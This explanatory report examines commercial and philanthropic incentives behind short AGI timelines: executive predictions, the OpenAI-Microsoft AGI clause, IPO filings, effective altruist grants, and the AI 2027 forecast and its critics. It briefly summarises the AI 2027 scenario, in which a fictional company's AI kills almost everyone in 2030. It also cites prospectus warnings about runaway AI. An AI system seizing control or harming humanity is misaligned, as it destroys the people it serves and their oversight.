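Musk's statements also shifted within a few months. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported the longest timeline. By late September, a Russian technology report, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), gave his date as the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. In November, the blog post *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) quoted him as announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". He may have meant a different milestone each time, since surpassing one person, surpassing everyone in every field and surpassing all of humanity combined are separate achievements.

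Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, thinks Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. In April 2024 the predicted event was about 20 months away, and in August 2026 it was 16 months away, so the wait had shortened by only about four months in more than two years. But Musk also changed the event he was predicting. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single person, and in 2026 he predicted AI with superhuman performance at everything except physical work.

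### Capital, staff, customers and rules

Companies spend enormous sums building advanced AI before it earns much, so they have to persuade investors that their future revenue will be very large. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion, or about 94 times its revenue. Its filing estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, and AI accounted for 93% of that figure, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). But the company's AI unit, which includes the social network X, had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. An investor who expects AI to beat people at all digital work by the end of 2027 will find the $1.75 trillion valuation much easier to accept.

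Anthropic depends less on promises than it once did. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026), about a leaked draft, stressed the losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss to accounting, because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes that were, in effect, already shares. He calculates that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It could therefore survive for some time without having to excite new investors. But its plans still assume extraordinary growth, because it has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Some of those contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls.

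Investors who already own part of an AI company gain when other people come to expect AGI soon, because their stake becomes more valuable. Son made his "very, very soon" remark in January 2025, and in March SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital suits this kind of promise because it backs companies with no immediate profits and technologies that don't exist yet. He calls the result "deep hype", which differs from ordinary hype because the promised transformation is too far off for anyone to check. The term fits talk about the singularity, but it doesn't fit the predictions by Legg and Musk, which include dates and so can be checked.

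Short timelines may also help companies hire. A researcher who thinks AGI is three years away has a stronger reason to join a leading laboratory now than one who thinks it is 40 years away. Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously attracted at least one such researcher, named Coxon, who joined in 2026 and later resigned, according to the news site The State of AI. Coxon said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing.

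An older email shows that OpenAI's founders were willing to consider recruitment when deciding what to make public. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever privately told his fellow founders that sharing all their research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", even though they might later share less. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. The email was about openness, not timelines, so it doesn't show that recruitment influenced the founders' predictions about AGI.

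Predictions can also be part of a sales pitch. In December 2026 Altman appeared with the head of Amazon Web Services at that company's annual customer conference (Moore, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, 2026). He said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Many people in the audience were deciding which AI services to buy, and anyone who believed him had a reason to sign up with OpenAI rather than wait for a competitor.

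The effect on regulation is harder to predict, because companies use short timelines to ask for different things. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for stricter export controls on AI chips and 50 gigawatts of new electricity for the industry by 2027. The controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and Anthropic needed the power. Musk has used the prospect of powerful AI to argue that his own company must build it before others do, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI, whose leaders had talked about superhuman AI for years, joined Google and Meta in opposing a Californian bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest models.

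More recently, company leaders have asked for limits on their own companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI laboratories to agree on a limit to how smart superintelligence may become and to require safeguards before each increase. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier.

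A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does has no obligation to slow down until everyone else agrees. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's later filing this way and concludes that the company will not slow its most advanced work on its own. A shared limit could also protect the companies already ahead, but it would restrict the product their valuations depend on, so a purely self-interested company would not obviously propose one.

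### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether it had built AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes the partnership, which began in 2019 when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This clause fitted the stated mission of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, because it prevented one corporation from owning AGI.

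The clause also gave the two companies opposite interests, because OpenAI could keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would keep its access if OpenAI never did. Their later agreement to tie AGI to $100 billion in profit made an early declaration much harder. Nadella may have been sincere when he complained in February 2025 about companies that declare AGI, but his view also suited Microsoft's interests under the contract.

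The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025 and removed it in April 2026.

| Period | What would change when AGI arrived | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | OpenAI's board, with a profit test added later |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods if these had not already ended in 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 | An independent panel of experts, after a declaration by OpenAI |
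| Since April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody |

Under the second version, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. Press reports put Microsoft's share at 20%. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue before the panel's confirmation.

OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. It will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, which news outlets noticed at once. One headline was *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that Microsoft will now profit mainly as a large shareholder in OpenAI.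 This brings the two companies' interests closer, since both gain if investors think OpenAI is near AGI.

The business reasons for the change may have had little to do with AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google when it signed the new terms. OpenAI also wanted to sell more widely. Even so, a contract that depends on AGI arriving is hard to manage when nobody can agree on whether it has arrived.

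OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force. This is weak evidence against the idea that its leaders will say whatever earns them the most money, although the profit test and later the panel made such a declaration harder. Three months after the clause ended, Altman said that the singularity had arrived. The timing looks convenient, but AI systems had also improved greatly by then, and he had already written in June 2025, while the clause was still in force, that "the takeoff has started".

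### What companies tell people who buy their shares

A chief executive who gives a wrong date for AGI on a podcast loses very little, but a company that misleads investors in its prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares to the public, may face lawsuits. Comparing the prospectus with the leader's public predictions is therefore a useful check on how firmly the company will stand behind them.

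SpaceX makes large claims in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but qualifies them with warnings. It cautions investors "not to place undue reliance" on its statements about the future size of its markets. The glossary has entries for "AI", "frontier model" and "Kardashev Type II", a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, but not for AGI.

On other subjects, SpaceX has been more cautious than Musk, telling investors that data centres in space and settlements on Mars rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) contrasts this warning with Musk's public statements. US law requires companies to list such risks whether or not their leaders expect them to happen, which could also explain the contrast.

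Anthropic's filing comes closer to assuming a short timeline, but gives no date. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. In his reading, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also warns that progress could outpace its safety work. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights the company's admission that it may not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred". These warnings about rapid progress commit Anthropic to far less than Amodei's statement a month earlier, which put AI that could take over the internet six to twelve months away.

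Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger for investors by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as routine.

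OpenAI began its IPO process by filing its first papers confidentially in June 2026, so its approach was still unknown at that point, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

### Are short timelines marketing?

Critics who call short timelines marketing can point to all of these interests. The people who predict AGI soonest tend to run or own companies that need money, staff and customers, and the prediction helps them get all three. They also lose little if they are wrong. When a date approaches, they can choose a later one or change the milestone from AGI to superintelligence or the singularity. Some critics extend the argument to warnings of catastrophe. Bloomberg describes them as accusing Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as "so good that they’re bad".

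The critics have more trouble explaining people who believed in short timelines before they could profit from them. Legg made his forecast in 2009, before DeepMind existed, and his date has stayed at 2028 through the company's founding, its sale to Google and the arrival of ChatGPT. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before announcing OpenAI. His warning is weaker evidence than Legg's forecast, because he gave no date and was already running a company that invested in start-ups. A few months after the warning, he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

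Founders who believed in AGI early on are probably sincere, but that doesn't make them typical of people who know the field. Suppose 100 engineers each expect AGI in a different year from 2030 to 2129, so that their average date is mid-2079. If the ten with the earliest dates start AGI companies, the founders' average is mid-2034. The public then hears a date 45 years earlier than the whole group's average, even though nobody has lied or exaggerated. The ten founders might still be right.

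Warnings of extinction seem an odd way to advertise. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and few other companies describe their products in such terms. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes "We might cause the end of civilization" as "a doozy of a risk factor". If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to attract investors, its prospectus would be the best place to make them vivid, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus tones them down.

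The State of AI makes a more careful version of the criticism, arguing that for years these warnings had almost no downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the responsible choice. This could be true among customers and recruits even if the warnings frighten investors. Anthropic may also be sincere, because a company can benefit from saying what it believes.

Altman's changing statements about AI risk support neither side well. He stressed the risk of extinction in 2015, said in late 2023 that he didn't think everyone would die, and didn't mention extinction in *The Intelligence Age*. By September 2026 he was saying that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In December he told the podcast that he was not very confident that fully automated AI research would go well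 for people. A critic can find a commercial motive for both his warnings and his reassurances, but if the marketing theory can explain anything he might say, his statements aren't evidence for it.

Leaders of many rich technology companies have said the opposite, which is another difficulty for the critics. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never worried about it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Their companies would also benefit from excitement about AI, so wanting to sell AI doesn't automatically lead people to predict imminent AGI.

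Their interests differ somewhat from those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Large companies with profitable businesses don't need to raise money on a distant promise, and talk of danger may attract regulators. Microsoft's interests also depended on its contract with OpenAI. Zuckerberg's tone changed once Meta had more at stake. In July 2025, while hiring researchers at great expense for a new laboratory, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to large language models, and it would benefit if investors concluded that those models were a dead end.

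Company leaders see unreleased models and unfinished training runs, which should also help them predict the next year or so. This knowledge is less useful for longer forecasts, because progress may meet obstacles that nobody has seen yet. It also doesn't lead everyone to the same view; LeCun, for example, worked inside a leading laboratory and expected slow progress. Altman said on the December podcast that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what much smarter models would be able to do, or how quickly.

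### What a motive can and can't prove

A motive to say something makes the statement weaker evidence. It doesn't make the statement false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. An executive with inside information would announce that it is coming in 90% of the cases where it really is, and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. On hearing the announcement, the listener should raise the 30% as follows:

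(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.56, or 56%

Now suppose the executive needs to raise money and would make the announcement 90% of the time in either case:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.30, or 30%

The listener has learned nothing from the announcement, and should go back to 30% and look for other evidence. Going below 30% because the speaker has a motive would be a mistake, unless the speaker were more likely to make the announcement when AGI was far away.

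An executive can sincerely believe something and still be biased or wrong. They may have come to believe it partly because it was profitable, or because doubters left the company.

Private documents are some of the best evidence of sincerity, because the writer isn't trying to impress the public. In a May 2015 email, made public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is consistent with what Altman was saying publicly at the time, and shows that competition with Google was part of the project from the start. Emails that dismissed AGI as a story for investors would be strong evidence for critics who doubt that leaders believe their own predictions.

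A speaker's willingness to give up money is also evidence about their motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* author, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away, but he didn't know that when he refused. This makes it difficult to see his short timelines as a sales technique. Marcus has twice offered to bet a million dollars against Musk's predictions, and Musk didn't reply. His silence is weak evidence about his beliefs, because a million dollars is trivial to him and he may not have wanted to give a critic attention.

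A fairer test would track the same person's predictions as their financial interests change. If executives' predicted dates for AGI moved later after they sold their shares, or earlier before each round of fundraising, the critics would have a much stronger case. Researchers could also compare executives with colleagues who see the same unreleased models but own no shares. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet, and it would be hard because almost everyone with that access is paid partly in shares.

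## How have effective altruist funders and writers spread short timelines?

Company leaders may profit when other people expect AGI soon. Funders linked to effective altruism mostly give money away, and they want governments, researchers and students to prepare for AGI. They have paid for forecasts, and for training people in policy, journalism and research who might act on those forecasts. But their best-known early forecast didn't give a particularly short timeline, and the most widely read later one, *AI 2027*, was more the result of a few writers' work than of any large grant.

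### Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that the foundation's beliefs affected the whole field of AI safety because it had about $20 billion, probably most of the field's money.

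Cotra tried to forecast when "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated computing power as the main obstacle. She first used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs while a child grows up, to about 10⁴¹, what all nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted these estimates, then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the largest possible training run reaches the required amount of computation.

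As an invented example, suppose training needs 10³⁴ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and the richest developer can afford 10²⁴, which leaves a gap of a factor of 10¹⁰. If cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets together close a factor of ten every three years, the gap closes in 2050. If they close a factor of ten every two years, it closes in 2040. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress.

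Cotra's median forecast was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This was only about a decade earlier than researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, according to AI Prophecy Index.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) circulated as a draft, along with a long interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021). The project grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Cotra wrote in the draft that her conclusions were her own and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and that one purpose of sharing it was to inform people in EA.

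Open Philanthropy published criticism alongside the draft. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* announced a review by David Roodman, who mainly objected to Cotra's "ecumenical approach" of combining rival estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the method more broadly, arguing that a forecaster could choose numbers that would produce almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled changing the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a very different median of about 2030. The AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts also shows his estimate moving from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November.

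This partly supports Yudkowsky, since two people who took the method seriously still ended up 20 years apart. But the spreadsheet also let them see which assumptions they disagreed about, and later data favoured the ones that implied shorter timelines. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a model that originally gave 2040. The AI Futures Project found that, with newer figures for computing and algorithms, the same model gave a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

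### Grants for forecasting, policy and journalism

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The head of this programme gives short timelines as one reason for the rapid increase, and says that people who took them seriously "are looking increasingly correct". Another reason, which has little to do with timelines, is that Coefficient expects other donors to bring a lot of new money to the field and wants organisations to be large enough to use it.

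Some of this money pays for more work on timelines. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. A shorter timeline can therefore lead to grants for research that other forecasters use. This research doesn't necessarily push forecasts earlier. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.08 million over three years for the institute that runs the LEAP panel, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025). (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and supplies most of Coefficient's money.) LEAP's experts later gave a conditional median of 2050, which doesn't support short timelines.

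Other grants fund training for work in government. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11.5 million over two years for a think tank where two AI Futures Project researchers, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead, held fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship places technology specialists in policy jobs in Washington. Granted AI, a database that draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023 and only $210,000 from the three other foundations it found. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. Open Philanthropy also gave the research organisation RAND $5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. These grants put people who know the arguments about AGI close to officials, but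 they don't show when those people expect AGI or which date they recommend.

Funders have given much less to journalism. Open Philanthropy first recommended $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains early-career journalists to cover AI and other new technologies. A copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* gives an updated figure of $999,000. The Tarbell Center, which now runs the fellowship, offers a stipend of up to $70,000 and a nine-month placement at a newsroom such as the Guardian, Bloomberg or TIME. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several EA and AI safety funders among the donors, along with Alexander's grants programme, but also a family foundation of the economist Robert Shiller.

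Tarbell's stated policy is that donors have no say in what its fellows and grantees report, and the host newsrooms edit the fellows' stories. Both help prevent funders from dictating a position, but funders still influence subject matter, because a newsroom with a subsidised AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. A list of donors doesn't show whether those stories favour early dates for AGI.

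Open Philanthropy has also paid for videos and explainers. Longterm Wiki's *Michael Specter*, another copy of the grants database, lists three grants totaling $7.3 million between 2021 and 2023 for Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, though none was specifically for AI. Open Philanthropy also gave $550,000 to Sage, which Eli Lifland co-founded, for public explainers and demonstrations of what AI can do.

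80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy has long funded, advises people on choosing careers through articles, a podcast, a job board and free individual advice. It used to recommend careers across many causes, with AI near the top. In March 2025 it announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people work on AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030, though it kept its older advice online. Some people in EA objected that newcomers would now see one cause promoted far above the others.

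Timelines matter a great deal to someone choosing a career. A student who expects AGI in 2060 can spend eight years on a doctorate and a first research post, while one who expects it in 2030 may want a job in the field next year. 80,000 Hours' advice therefore gives readers a practical reason to settle on a date, and its job board lists positions they can apply for. EA Funds has also turned toward AI, replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund.

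### What safety leaders expected in early 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees when they expected AGI. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for people who lead work on existential risk. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The definition included physical jobs, and several respondents said their dates would be earlier if it did not.

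Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of these respondents, 22% thought AGI at least as likely as not by the end of 2030, and 73% by the end of 2035. None of these leaders chose a date later than 2045, while AI Impacts' combined forecast for HLMI was 2047. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because HLMI is a harder milestone and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered more than two years earlier.

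Selection explains some of the rest. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to devote a career to making it safe, so is unlikely to become a leader in the field. The organisers also chose whom to invite. One critic within the movement thought the guests represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also complained that well-connected people had written memos for attendees to read before the survey. An organiser accepted that the event favoured people worried about existential risk, but doubted the memos had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Memos about which risks to fund would also probably affect answers about funding more than they would affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

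The leaders also wanted to spend more on persuasion. When they were asked in the survey which kinds of work most needed a large increase in resources, advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy were among their most popular choices. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

### Who wrote *AI 2027*, and who paid for it

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and then speed up the research that produces their successors. By the end of the year, those successors far surpass people at every mental task. The story has two endings: in one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, the company slows down for a few months and people survive.

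Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecast the supply of AI chips. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' drafts in an engaging style. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said he thought Alexander had spent much less time on the project than the others but had probably contributed a great deal to its success.

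The AI Futures Project's money came mainly from outside Open Philanthropy. The project says its main supporters are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The investor Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors. On a fundraising page, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from that fund and $3.05 million from private donors, both announced five months after the scenario came out. Not every donor shared the scenario's timeline. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave a token sum on the same page although he expected much slower progress.

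The AI 2027 team chose the year before building most of the numerical models. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. The timeline calculations came much later, and Lifland told AXRP that they mainly explained the team's reasoning. By February 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. One author wrote in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it was "too late to rewrite the whole thing", so they published it anyway.

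The AI 2027 scenario spread faster than its writers expected. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The writers appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released a video based on the scenario that drew millions of views.

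The story also reached the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told a New York Times columnist in May 2025 that he had read it. The group planned to run exercises for senior officials in Washington that month. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the president, China and the head of a leading company. The group had already run about 30 of these, and two participants said the exercise had led them to change careers.

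### The curve that reached infinity

AI 2027 used two models to support its date. The simpler one extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the horizon was about 15 minutes at 80% success, and the model assumed that its first doubling would take 4.5 months. The model also relied on guesses about how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace a company's best programmers. Lifland guessed ten years of human work.

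They gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total stays below 45 months however large n becomes. The model therefore predicts an infinite time horizon in less than four years, even before it adds any speedup from AI helping with AI research. The starting point also makes almost no difference, as the table shows for a target of ten working years of 2,000 hours each.

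| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting AI system 60 billion times worse delays the model's predicted date by only about eight months. Peter Johnson, an early critic, joked that the model would produce AGI within a few years from "a sloth with an abacus". The forecasters replied in their roundup of reactions that they had built this part quickly and that nobody should apply it to such a weak starting point. They relied more on their second model, which started from AI scores on a set of research tasks and then estimated how long it would take to overcome what still kept AI from doing real work.

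In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes for an EA audience, published a much longer critique of both models. One of its best arguments was that two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's past results almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. There were only 11 results, too few to show which curve was right. titotal also noticed that a graph Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as a test of the scenario didn't come from the published model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

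Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues conceded some of this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They corrected the time-horizon model for both critics' points and made a few smaller improvements of their own. These changes moved the model's median date for a "superhuman coder" from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's assumptions. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

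They kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. They also thought that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes more new skills than going from thousand-year projects to two-thousand-year ones. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take exactly 10% less time than the last.

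Lifland and titotal also disagreed about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal objected to people "basing life decisions" on it and preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AGI in that decision amounts to assuming it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, praised the critique but defended using imperfect models. Both sides can be right, because a 30% chance of AGI soon justifies making a backup plan but not dropping out of law school.

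### A most likely year in the title

From the start, *AI 2027* stated in a front-page footnote that its authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than the date in its scenario, but many readers missed or ignored the footnote. In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the introduction, in which they first admit that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive.

A detailed scenario tends to reach AGI sooner than its writers' median forecast, even if every step in it is the most likely one. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, any of which could delay AGI. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a writer who chooses the most likely outcome for each will leave out all three.

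Press coverage made the date sound even firmer. The headline in the business magazine Inc began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", according to the AI Futures Project's list of errors. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%. Several outlets then mistook the default forecast on the group's new website for Kokotajlo's view, although it was labeled as using Lifland's numbers. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's forecast. In January 2026, his 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

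Specialists could also read the scenario as a strong warning. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the institute's researchers complained that other commentators were burying the main point, that the scenario's authors saw a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years. The researcher agreed with the authors.

AI 2027 is partly responsible for the confusion because its title names a single year. Lifland acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the name had led many people to focus on the date, more than the team had expected. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was what the team wanted to convey.

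### Later, then sooner

Since publication, the group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The table gives the two best-known authors' median forecasts for an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
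| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 mostly because their new forecasting model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one. They had decided that partly automated research would speed up progress less than they first thought, and this correction changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

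New evidence mattered more in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons and the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion a year. But judgment still played a large part. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him.

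By August, the group had added two more methods, and all three gave similar dates. This made Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that even their most aggressive August model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027.

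The publication of later dates in 2025 is evidence of honesty, because newspapers were bound to report them as a retreat and an advocate who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish them. The revisions are less reassuring about precision, because three methods agreed in August and one new report overturned the result. The November post also repeated the problem with the original title. Its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was more certain than the forecasts in the text.

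### Do these forecasters mostly cite one another?

Critics of effective altruism argue that its members mistake agreement among friends for independent evidence. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an AI safety community that grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They argue that its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. People who learn to think about AI in this community then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they pass on its ideas.

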